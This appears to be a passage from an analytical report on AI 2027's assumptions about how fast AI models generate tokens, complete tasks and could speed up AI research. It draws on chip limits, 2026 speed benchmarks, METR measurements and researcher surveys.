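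Speculative decoding and a smaller model could each make fifty times human speed easier to reach. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Erdil estimates that this can halve the time per token, which would raise the earlier ceiling of 270 tokens per second to about 540. With the 5 trillion weights that Dean expects by September, the square-root rule would then raise it to about 760, or 57 times human speed. But this ceiling applies to a single copy with little stored context. The AI 2027 scenario requires 300,000 copies at fifty times human speed, and they would have to share chips in large batches, which makes each copy slower.

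These limits come from the memory and links of particular chips, not from the physical limits of computing, which are far higher.

### What each assumption does to the result

Communication has a smaller effect on Dean's quarterly speeds than on the fast extreme, because at 230 tokens per second each token already takes more than 4 milliseconds. Several other assumptions affect those speeds more. The table below starts from the first quarter of 2027, with four chips per model and 300 copies in each batch, and changes one assumption at a time. The changed results are not Dean's.

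| Change | Tokens per second | Times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 17 |
| Communication delays from Davies and colleagues (1.5 microseconds) | 180 | 14 |
| Communication delays from Erdil's simple formula | 160 | 12 |
| 6.3 trillion weights instead of 10 trillion | 270 | 20 |
| Numbers stored at 8 bits instead of 4 | 115 | 9 |
| Nvidia chips instead of the in-house chip | 100 | 8 |
| 100,000 tokens of context per copy instead of 20,000 | 68 | 5 |
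| Stored context one sixth the size | 460 | 35 |

The forecast is also inconsistent about the number of bits. Its quarterly table describes an 8-bit model, but its calculation of the two extremes uses 4 bits. The choice of chip matters because, for the same amount of arithmetic, Dean's in-house design has twice the bandwidth of an H100, while the Nvidia chip Dean projects for 2027 has slightly less than an H100. Dean expects AI to help companies design specialised chips during 2027, yet the table assumes the company is already running its AI researchers on them in the first quarter.

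The 6% share of computing power has no direct effect on speed. Halving it would halve the number of copies without changing how fast each one works, unless the company chose to run even fewer copies to make each one faster.

Dean's calculation also leaves out the chips' arithmetic speed, which can become the limit when batches are large. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so producing 69 million tokens per second from a model with 10 trillion weights would take 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. At 8 bits, the 400,000 H100s' worth of computing power in the first quarter could do at most 0.8 × 10²¹ per second. If the new chips worked twice as fast at 4 bits, they would still have to run at 86% of their maximum to reach that rate, and Erdil assumes that chips can sustain only about 70%.

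A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, would avoid this problem. Dean describes a model with 20 trillion weights that uses 2.5 trillion at a time, and treats it as equivalent to an ordinary model with 10 trillion. It would need a quarter of the ordinary model's arithmetic. But 300 copies together would use nearly all of the 20 trillion weights, so the chips would have to read 10 terabytes of weights at each step instead of 5, and the speed would fall from 230 to about 165 tokens per second.

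Context length has the largest effect in the table, and it is hard to predict for AI researchers. A copy that works on a large program for days may need far more than 20,000 tokens in view, or it may manage with short notes. Model design could offset the extra memory that longer contexts need. Erdil compares Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360 kilobytes for each token of context, with DeepSeek-V3, which compresses this to about 60 kilobytes but requires extra arithmetic. If Dean's model used a sixth of the memory per token and each copy had 100,000 tokens of context, the two changes would roughly cancel out, and each copy would run at about 256 tokens per second.

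## How fast deployed models work

The leading AI models of autumn 2026 produced roughly 45 to 70 tokens per second, less than a third of the 230 that Dean forecast for the first quarter of 2027. AI agents typically finish the software tasks they can complete several times faster than skilled people do, well below the thirty times in AI 2027. Token rates are easy to measure, but companies choose them, so they don't show the models' maximum speed. Task speeds are more relevant to research but harder to find. METR has estimated how long people take on more than a hundred tasks, but it doesn't publish times for AI agents on the same tasks.

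### Token rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures the speed of the models that companies sell to software developers. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.1* puts Anthropic's leading model of September 2026 at 62 tokens per second. The rate ranges from 55 to 69 depending on the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

The figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also from September, are less consistent. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 45 to 49 tokens per second, while another Artificial Analysis snapshot lists 54 and a third lists 71. Different definitions of speed may explain part of the spread. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* divides the number of tokens by the length of the whole request, including the wait for the first token, but elsewhere Artificial Analysis counts only the time after text begins to arrive.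 Newer versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since replaced both models.

These rates are close to those of 2024, when the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Lifland and Jurkovic list ran at 58 and 66 tokens per second. Models have become far more capable since then, and chips have improved, but Anthropic's best model doesn't write noticeably faster. The improvements in chips probably went toward running larger models and serving more users. Outsiders can't check this for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

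Smaller models run faster. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model that trails the leading models in overall intelligence, runs at 204 tokens per second, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, runs at about 300, according to Tabbit, a site that repeats Artificial Analysis data.

The table converts these rates into ratios of model to human thinking speed, using three-quarters of a word per token. The middle column of ratios uses AI 2027's assumption that people think at ten words per second. None of the ratios come from the sources.

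| Model | Tokens per second | Ratio if people think at 5 words per second | Ratio at 10 | Ratio at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 to 71 | 7 to 11 | 3.4 to 5.3 | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54 | 8 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 9 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | up to 135 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 204 | 31 | 15 | 8 |
| Dean's forecast, early 2027 | 230 | 35 | 17 | 9 |
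| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 300 | 45 | 23 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 31B on special chips | 3,431 | 515 | 257 | 129 |

Estimates of how much faster than a person a model thinks depend heavily on the assumed human rate. At 2.5 words per second, about the speed of ordinary talk, Fable 5.1 would run at 19 times human speed. At Steinhardt's 380 words per minute, it runs at about seven times human speed, which is already above his median forecast of five times for 2030. The human rate doesn't affect the comparison with Dean's forecast of 230 tokens per second, which Fable 5.1 would have to run 3.7 times faster to reach.

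### Fast modes and special chips

Some customers can already pay to close much of that gap. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from the same model, with no change in its capabilities. The wait before the first token doesn't shrink as much. Claude Opus 5 has a fast mode, and Artificial Analysis measured its standard speed at 54 tokens per second, so the fast version should reach at most about 135. Anthropic says only that fast mode runs the model in a different configuration. One way to get this speedup would be to serve fewer requests at once on the same chips.

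The price of extra speed has fallen. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it cost $150 per million output tokens, six times the usual $25 (Willison 2026). Fast mode for Opus 5 costs $50, twice the standard rate of $25 implied by the blended price that Artificial Analysis lists. Fast output from the more capable Fable 5.2 costs $80. Prices can fall for commercial reasons, so this is only weak evidence that the hardware cost of speed has fallen threefold.

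Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, saying that speed matters less there than when a person is waiting for each reply. Automated researchers would mostly do such tasks, which suggests that few customers today would pay for speed in this kind of work. An AI company racing to improve its own models could well choose to pay for it. In the launch announcement that Willison quotes, Anthropic wrote that its teams had already been building with the faster version of Opus 4.6. The speeds available to the public may therefore be lower than those the companies' own researchers use.

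Chips designed for speed can generate tokens much faster, at least with small models. According to Nvidia, Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chips, with 100,000 tokens of context. The software for these chips schedules exchanges between chips in advance and overlaps them with calculation, which reduces the communication delays that limit Dean's fast extreme.

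Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion weights, while Dean's model for early 2027 has 10 trillion. If speed falls with the square root of a model's size, as Erdil finds for ordinary chips, Gemma's 3,431 tokens per second would become about 190 for Dean's model. This conversion is very rough, because a model 300 times larger would need far more of the chips Gemma ran on and far more communication between them. Still, it suggests that the record speeds for small models don't show Dean's forecast to be too low.

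### Why a time horizon is not a speed

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines METR's best-known measure, a model's 50% time horizon, as the time that people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, records whether the AI succeeds, and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The calculation doesn't include the time the AI takes, although the horizon is easily mistaken for a measure of speed because its unit is hours.

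METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at a little under five hours, meaning the model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person that long. The horizon would be the same whether the model itself needed half an hour or ten hours for the task. A doubled horizon also doesn't imply a doubled speed, since a model can succeed at harder tasks by reasoning for longer.

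One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Converting it into a research speedup would require separate data on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves.

### Clock times on the same tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when AI agents complete a task successfully, they are "typically several times faster than humans". METR gives no exact ratio because the time depends heavily on which company serves the model and how the agent is set up. This is consistent with Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate that the systems of early 2025 worked at about five times human speed on the same kind of task.

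The human times used in the comparison are well documented. METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time comes from contractors, who have an average of about five years of relevant experience. METR asks them to work as quickly as possible and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the remaining tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks.

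Some of these choices raise the ratio and others lower it. The contractors know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long that professional would take. It also expects top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster than its contractors. AI 2027's superhuman coder has to be thirty times faster than the best of those engineers. If the best engineer worked twice as fast as METR's contractors, an AI five times faster than the contractors would be only 2.5 times faster than the engineer. An ordinary average of the human times would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean, which would raise the ratio from 5 to about 6.

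METR says AI agents are faster largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they have less to look up. They also write faster, but METR doesn't give this as the main reason. The comparison covers only successes, which may be the tasks where writing everything in one go happened to work.

A much higher figure comes from GDPval, a set of tasks from professional jobs. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* states that models can do some of these tasks about 100 times faster than human experts. This ratio is plausible for drafting a document, where the model has little to wait for, but the speedup may be much smaller in a workplace. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to write a report and the model needs four minutes. If someone then spends half an hour checking the model's report, the whole job is only about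 12 times faster.

Newer models are completing tasks faster, but comparisons between models don't show how their speed compares with a person's. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, OpenAI estimates from simulations that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scores higher, at 72.6% compared with 65.7%. On a second computer-use test, OpenAI reports a 1.9-fold increase in speed, which it attributes partly to changes in the software around the model.

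METR has also piloted a test on a typical AI engineering task, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 as an assistant. Because everyone gets the same amount of time, the test compares how much people achieve with each model and can't show how long an AI would take alone.

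### Reasoning, retries and waiting

Two models with similar token rates can differ widely in task speed, and so can two settings of one model. GPT-6 Astra writes at almost the same rate at every effort level, but on the tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index its highest setting takes six times as long as its lowest:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Seconds before the answer begins | Minutes per task |
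|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 37 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 97 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 million | 200 | 19.2 |

Most of the extra tokens are reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Gaining the last two points of score adds about ten minutes per task. The choice of provider makes little difference to the time for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 23.5 minutes per task from the fastest provider and 25.4 from the slowest.

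Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have similar thinking-speed ratios in the snapshots that put them at 62 and 71 tokens per second. But Fable 5.1 used about 110 million tokens on the index, twice as many as Astra at maximum effort, so it would need about 2.3 times as long to complete the index. Artificial Analysis did not make this comparison.

In late November 2026, the ten highest-scoring entries in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* took between 10 and 42 minutes per task, and the top entry was the slowest. At 42 minutes, it would be working at thirty times human speed if a person needed 21 hours for the same task. Artificial Analysis doesn't time people on these tasks, so the true ratio is unknown. Its figures also understate clock time, because it calculates them by dividing the number of tokens by the output speed, which leaves out any time the model spends waiting for a program to finish.

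Waiting for code to run can take up most of an AI's time on a task. Suppose a hypothetical task takes a person two hours, including 20 minutes while code runs. An AI that does everything else ten times as fast needs 10 minutes plus the same 20, so it finishes the task four times as fast. A fast mode that makes the model 2.5 times as fast cuts the 10 minutes to 4 and raises the overall speedup from four to five. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of task speed excludes the time experiments take to run, so if the code in this example is an experiment, they would call the first AI ten times as fast. Speedups measured by total elapsed time will therefore tend to be lower than AI 2027's figures, even when the AI is equally good.

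Failed attempts also take time. An agent that takes a sixth as long as a person per attempt and succeeds on half its attempts needs two attempts on average, so it is three times as fast as the person, provided that someone can tell a success from a failure. On some tasks, retrying would not help. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

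Running several copies at once can save the time lost to retries, but by the same result, six copies of that agent attempting every task would solve at most about two-thirds of them. Extra copies also couldn't do much to shorten a single attempt, because METR deliberately excludes tasks that people could easily split up. The kind of long task it has in mind is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem.

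Longer working hours help more reliably. An agent that is five times faster per hour and runs around the clock takes 1/21 as much calendar time as someone who works a 40-hour week, provided it doesn't have to wait overnight for a human decision.

Such stops delay METR's own evaluations. Each evaluation consists of about 1,000 attempts by AI agents and should take about a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because the software that runs the tasks breaks down, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check whether the agents cheated.

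### How far today's speeds are from the forecasts

Dean forecasts 230 tokens per second for early 2027, now only weeks away. At standard speed, the leading models that companies sell were measured at a fifth to a third of that rate. Dean's figure is about 1.7 times the rate of Opus 5 in fast mode, but it depends on in-house chips. With the Nvidia chips that Dean projects, the same calculation gives about 100 tokens per second. Opus 5 in fast mode already exceeds that, though it may be a smaller model than the forecast assumes. The forecast therefore looks high for what companies normally sell, but reasonable for what a company could give its own researchers if it were willing to run fewer copies.

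Token rates are much weaker evidence about the thirtyfold task speed, which also depends on how many tokens an AI needs. To work thirty times as fast as a person thinking at ten words per second, an AI with Fable 5.1's thinking-speed ratio of 4.7 would have to finish a job with 16% of the tokens the person would need, even if it never had to wait for a program. For a job that takes the person two hours, that is about 15,000 tokens in four minutes. At 230 tokens per second, the AI could use 58% as many tokens as the person, and at AI 2027's 400 it could use just as many.

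The most relevant evidence on the thirtyfold speed is METR's statement that agents are "several times faster", which covers only tasks that current agents can already complete. If "several" means five, agents would have to become six times faster at tasks to reach thirty. Going from 62 to 230 tokens per second would make them at most 3.7 times faster, and less where they spend time waiting for code to run. The remaining factor of 1.6 or more would have to come from AIs that need fewer tokens and fewer attempts to get the work right.

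## What researchers expect from faster colleagues

No company has researchers who work thirty times as fast as people, so forecasters guess how much such researchers would speed up progress and ask AI researchers for their guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland do both to get their progress multipliers of 5 for the superhuman coder and 25 for the superhuman AI researcher.

### From coding 100 times faster to research 5 times faster

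Kokotajlo and Lifland separate choosing experiments from carrying them out. In their main case, superhuman coders take over carrying out the experiments while elite human scientists keep directing the research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the coding speedup from the definition's 30 to about 100, a round guess, because there are many agents and each matches the company's best coder. This assumes that the agents' numbers and skill together add only about another factor of three. If the agents could divide the work perfectly, coding would go at least 900 times faster.

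In the next calculation, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume only that coding takes almost no time, and do not use the figure of 100. They guess how much more a company could then learn from the same computing power. The middle values below are geometric averages that do not appear in the forecast.

| Change | Guessed effect on research speed | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Moving computing power to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
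| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Wasting less computing power | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
| All five multiplied | 3.4 to 10 | 5.8 |

The first row has the largest effect. Suppose a company's best project gets 20% of the chips. Giving it all of them today would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code for the next experiment. If coding took almost no time, the next experiment could start as soon as the last one finished, and having all the chips could make the project about five times faster. The company would then have less reason to spread its chips over weaker projects.

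The 90% interval of 3.4 to 10 assumes that the five guesses are independent. If Kokotajlo and Lifland were too optimistic or too pessimistic about all five at once, the range would run from 1.9 to 18. They acknowledge that their real uncertainty is wider than the interval, and settle on an estimate of 5. They think the true figure could be higher because superhuman coders would also help somewhat with choosing experiments, but note that the same method gives an implausibly high answer for the next milestone.

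Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* describes interviews with eight researchers in 2024. Their accounts suggest that coding and debugging take up a large part of a project, while forming hypotheses and planning take relatively little time. Most of the eight believed that AI able to solve the existing tests of research engineering would significantly accelerate their work, though "significantly" could mean 1.5 times as fast or 5 times as fast.

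In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later, in significant part because it had lowered its estimates of how much AI would speed up research before then.

### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

Superhuman AI researchers would also choose the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate their progress multiplier in three ways.

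The first method extends the list of guesses. It starts from the superhuman coder's 5 and multiplies by 1.5 to 3 each for better use of chips, for debugging and stopping experiments early, and for running smaller experiments, then by 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate ones. Research taste would improve by a factor of 2 to 8 because the AIs could think much more about each choice, and by another 1.5 to 5 because they would think better. A factor of 0.3 to 1 penalizes the blind spots that copies share. The result is 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900.

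Kokotajlo and Lifland reject this figure because it "feels too high". They don't say which guesses are wrong, but some of the gains probably overlap. Stopping an experiment early and designing a smaller one may save the same chip time, so multiplying the two gains would count it twice. The list for the superhuman coder has the same weakness, so the longer list's failure is also a reason to doubt the 5.8.

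The second method goes from today's company to one staffed by superhuman AI researchers in four steps, changing one thing at a time.

| Step | Effect | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make every researcher 30 times faster | 7 | 7 | Polls about computing power, adjusted by judgement |
| Add 30 times as many workers | 3 | 21 | Brainstorming |
| Raise everyone to the level of the best researcher | 2.5 | 52 | Survey of eight people |
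| Allow for less variety among the workers | About 0.5 | 26 | A "wild" guess of 0.28 to 0.95 |

Speed enters at the first step. Suppose a researcher normally has 3,000 hours of chip time for a week's work. At thirty times the speed, the researcher does a week's thinking in less than six hours, and in that time the same chips supply only 100 hours. Each week of thinking therefore produces less progress than before, but thirty such weeks fit into one calendar week.

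To estimate how much less, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers with a tenth of their usual computing power would progress at 40% of their usual pace. They extend this to a thirtieth by assuming that every further tenfold cut would have the same proportional effect:

gain from speed = 30 × 0.4^(log₁₀ 30)

They give the second part of this formula as 0.22, which makes the gain 6.6, or about 7. The correct value is 0.26, which makes the gain 7.7 and would raise the chain's final result from 26 to about 29. This error matters much less than the choice of 40%.

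For the second step, the forecasters brainstormed what thirty times as many workers could do if chips were the bottleneck. The extra workers could watch experiments, improve their design, think more about the results, and pursue subjects that need few compute-heavy experiments, such as the theory of machine learning. The estimate of 3 has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.

### The polls behind the chain

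The 40% comes indirectly from two informal polls. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much computing power. About 26% chose less than 20% faster, 37% chose more than twice as fast, and the rest chose the option in between. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, and their median estimate was only 18% faster.

Only the Slack poll covered the case that matters for the chain, a cut to a tenth of today's computing power. The median answer was that research would go at 60% of its current pace, with answers ranging from 20% to 100%. The six answers seem to come from five people, because one person gave separate figures for theoretical and experimental work, and Kokotajlo and Lifland counted both. They then lowered the median to 40%, reasoning that researchers at leading AI companies depend more on computing power than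 the safety researchers polled.

It is reasonable to adjust in that direction, but the size of the adjustment is a guess, and the first step of the chain is very sensitive to it. The gains below come from the same formula, and only the 40% row corresponds to a figure in the forecast.

| Pace of research with a tenth of the computing power | Gain from working 30 times faster |
|---|---|
| 10% (progress falls as much as computing power) | 1 |
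| 20% (lowest answer) | 2.8 |
| 40% (Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption) | 7.7 |
| 60% (median answer) | 14 |
| 100% (highest answer, for theoretical work) | 30 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree with each other about this step. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 because AIs can work around the clock. Kokotajlo would keep it at 7, partly because they asked people about a tenfold cut in computing power, and the answers may not apply to a sixtyfold or hundredfold cut. Using 10 would raise the chain's result from 26 to 37.

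The third step uses estimates from eight friends of the forecasters, all current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Their median answer was a factor of 6.25, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4. Because real companies already employ some of their best people, the forecasters reduce this factor to its square root, 2.5.

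The same eight friends estimated that research taste alone accounts for a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland square this to get a gain of about 10 from superhuman to superintelligent AI researchers, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250, so two of the forecast's largest jumps are based on the friends' answers.

These polls rule out some extreme views among the people who took part. None of the safety researchers thought that losing 90% of their computing power would reduce their progress by 90%, so all of them implied that faster workers would gain something. But the samples are far too small and unrepresentative to give an average for the profession. Even in a larger poll, respondents would still be estimating the effect of a change they had never seen, because nobody has done research at thirty times human speed.

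### Thirty copies of everyone, thirty times as fast

Kokotajlo and Lifland's third method draws on interviews about a workforce almost the same as the one they had in mind. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports what five current or former researchers at leading AI companies said in March 2024. The interviewers described a company that replaces each employee with thirty AI copies of the same ability, each working thirty times as fast. In this scenario, computing power for experiments keeps growing at its recent rate, and the company has extra chips to run the copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland also use thirty for both figures, and they say the match is a coincidence.

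Each researcher first considered a real project that had taken at least a month, then the pace of AI progress as a whole. For the second question, they estimated how long the copies would need to make a given number of years of normal progress. The table shows those answers as speedups. Its last column multiplies each person's guesses about four separate improvements: having no bugs, designing experiments better, running them at smaller scale and prioritising resources better.

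| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Speedup of 3 to 5 years of progress | Speedup of 10 or more years | Four improvements multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | No answer | Not all numerical |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps much more | No answer | 20 | 400 to 20,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | Not all numerical |
| 5 | No answer | 3 | 5 to 10 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

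The five researchers expect 900 times as much labour to produce a speedup of between 1.5 and 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the answers with a geometric mean of about 5. Without Researcher 3 it would be 3.5, and without Researcher 1 it would be 6.7. Even if the five had been a random sample of researchers at AI companies, a 90% interval for the average answer would run from about 2 to 13.

Forethought found the participants through existing professional networks rather than by random sampling, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade. This selection probably pushes the average up.

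Most of the five researchers thought the time experiments take to run would be the main limit. One said experiments already wait in a queue for chips, so extra labour would not help enormously. Others saw more room for improvement in small experiments, where writing the code takes longer than running it. But some methods work only at large scale. One gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested the idea only on small models could have wrongly abandoned it.

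The last column shows why long lists of guesses are unreliable. Researcher 3's separate guesses multiply to a speedup of at least 400, but the same person's direct answer was 20. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the separate guesses have a log-mean of 14 across the group, compared with 5 for the direct answers. Researcher 5's separate guesses, however, multiply to less than the direct answer. Part of the discrepancy may come from the questions, because most of the separate guesses covered only the experimental part of a project.

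Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 5.8 for the superhuman coder also comes from multiplying separate guesses. If it were too high by the same factor of 2.8, a direct estimate would be about 2. This comparison is rough, but there is no better check on the 5 because no survey asked people directly about a company with superhuman coders.

### Why the second and third methods agree

Kokotajlo and Lifland turn the interview result into a progress multiplier by first doubling the 5, because the interviews were about AI progress as a whole and the multiplier covers only software. They then multiply by the same 2.5 as in the chain, because superhuman AI researchers would all match the best person at the company. This gives 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

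They describe the closeness of 26 and 24 as surprising and adopt 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both methods use the 2.5, so that part would agree whatever its value. The chain also includes a penalty for lack of variety, while the third method doesn't, even though its last adjustment likewise replaces a varied staff with copies of the best. Applying the penalty to both, which the forecasters do not do, gives a different picture:

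| Company | Chain | March 2024 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Present staff, 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous | 21 | 10 |
| Everyone as good as the best | 52 | 24 |
| Less variety | 26 | 12 |

The first row is the fairest comparison because both columns describe nearly the same company. In that row, the chain's estimate is about twice the respondents' estimate. A multiplier of 12 fits the interviews at least as well as 25 does, but there were too few respondents to rule out either figure.

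Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, describes this evidence more modestly in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics argue that research needs computing power for experiments, and that AIs would have to be smarter than human researchers to use it much better. Alexander replies that intelligence and speed can help in many small ways even when computing power stays fixed. He cites "armchair attempts to enumerate possibilities" and a survey in which researchers mostly said their work would go "somewhat faster". He expects these small gains to compound as each generation of AI helps to build the next. His argument depends on the initial gain being real, but not on it being exactly 5 or 25.

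### What later surveys add

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The respondents estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

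The threshold is close to what AI 2027 expects from superhuman coders. If half of AI progress comes from software, making only that half five times as fast makes progress as a whole three times as fast. The specialists gave a median chance of 20% that the threshold would be reached, and the superforecasters gave 8%. Both figures allow for the possibility that AI able to do the research would not arrive in time.

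The survey also separated these two uncertainties. When participants assumed that AI systems would do better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the specialists' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. METR emphasises this near-agreement, but the result also suggests that the specialists didn't think such a capability would be enough to triple the pace of progress. They put the chance of a tripling above 50% only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

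With eight specialists, one different answer can change the median a lot. METR warns that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and that some may have understood a threefold acceleration differently. The forecasts also predate the evidence of acceleration at AI companies that led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their timelines in 2026.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) ran a larger interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, which does not estimate the speedup. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Limited computing power came up as a constraint in 11 interviews and limited data in 5. Some of those 11 researchers thought engineers could overcome the shortage of computing power by scaling up, while others saw physical limits that could prevent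 explosive growth.

One researcher at a leading company took the opposite view of the bottleneck, calling human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could evaluate their own answers. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Kokotajlo and Lifland make the same distinction by forecasting the superhuman coder before the superhuman AI researcher.

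The few numbers in the study come from individual participants' remarks. One participant expected a coding assistant that would make them three to five times as fast, and another suggested a tenfold uplift to AI researchers as a sign that automation had arrived. Field and colleagues found ten of their participants through recommendations and professional contacts, and researchers interested in the subject were presumably more likely to accept. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles, so the balance of opinion in the study depends on how many of each group took part.

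According to The Attack Surface, a newsletter by one of the interview study's authors, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 public statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The signatures show that many insiders take the prospect seriously, but the statement gives no figure for the resulting speedup and says its size is hard to predict.

### Three companies with the same computing power

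Greenblatt and Lifland compare whole companies in a thought experiment to try to avoid relying on polls or lists of separate gains. They keep total computing power fixed and vary how much human or AI thought goes with it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | At most today's median at leading companies | Similar to today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
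| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents NormalCorp after AIs have taken over its research. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any benefit from running a single experiment for decades, since the real company would have only one calendar year. They also assume the AI researchers have overcome any lack of variety.

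The argument from symmetry compares the step down from NormalCorp to SlowCorp with the step up to AutomatedCorp. Both change working time by a factor of 50, but the step down cuts staff only fivefold, while the step up increases it fiftyfold. Greenblatt guesses that the step down slows progress by at least a factor of 10 and that the step up speeds it up by a factor of about 20.

Because additional workers help less when a company already has many, Greenblatt and Lifland chose the numbers so that the fivefold drop in staff and the fiftyfold rise would have about the same effect, a factor of roughly three each.

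The result is lower than AI 2027's, although its assumptions are more generous. AutomatedCorp's workers are fifty times faster than people instead of thirty, and they lose nothing by being alike. Kokotajlo and Lifland's chain, without its penalty for lack of variety, gives 52 for slower workers, more than twice Greenblatt's 20. Lifland contributed to both estimates, so the difference shows how much the answer depends on how the question is posed.

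### Is the step up as large as the step down?

Losing an input can reduce output much more than gaining extra would raise it. In Greenblatt and Lifland's example of a wheat farm, a hundredth of the water would shrink the harvest drastically, but a hundred times as much water on the same land would add little. If AI companies now have about the right balance between researchers and chips, extra research labour might likewise add little.

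Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that labour and chips work well together only within a narrow range around today's balance, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025. Companies also can't get much faster or much better people by paying more, so today's mix of staff and chips doesn't show that additional speed or skill would be worthless.

They support this by imagining aliens who are fifty times slower than humans, have researchers only as good as our median ones, and own about as much computing power as we do. NormalCorp would look to the aliens much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. Greenblatt estimates that the aliens would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers wouldn't help because chips were the bottleneck. Unless we have a specific reason to think the benefits of speed run out near human speed, he argues, we should expect the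 step from the aliens to NormalCorp to be about as large as the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp.

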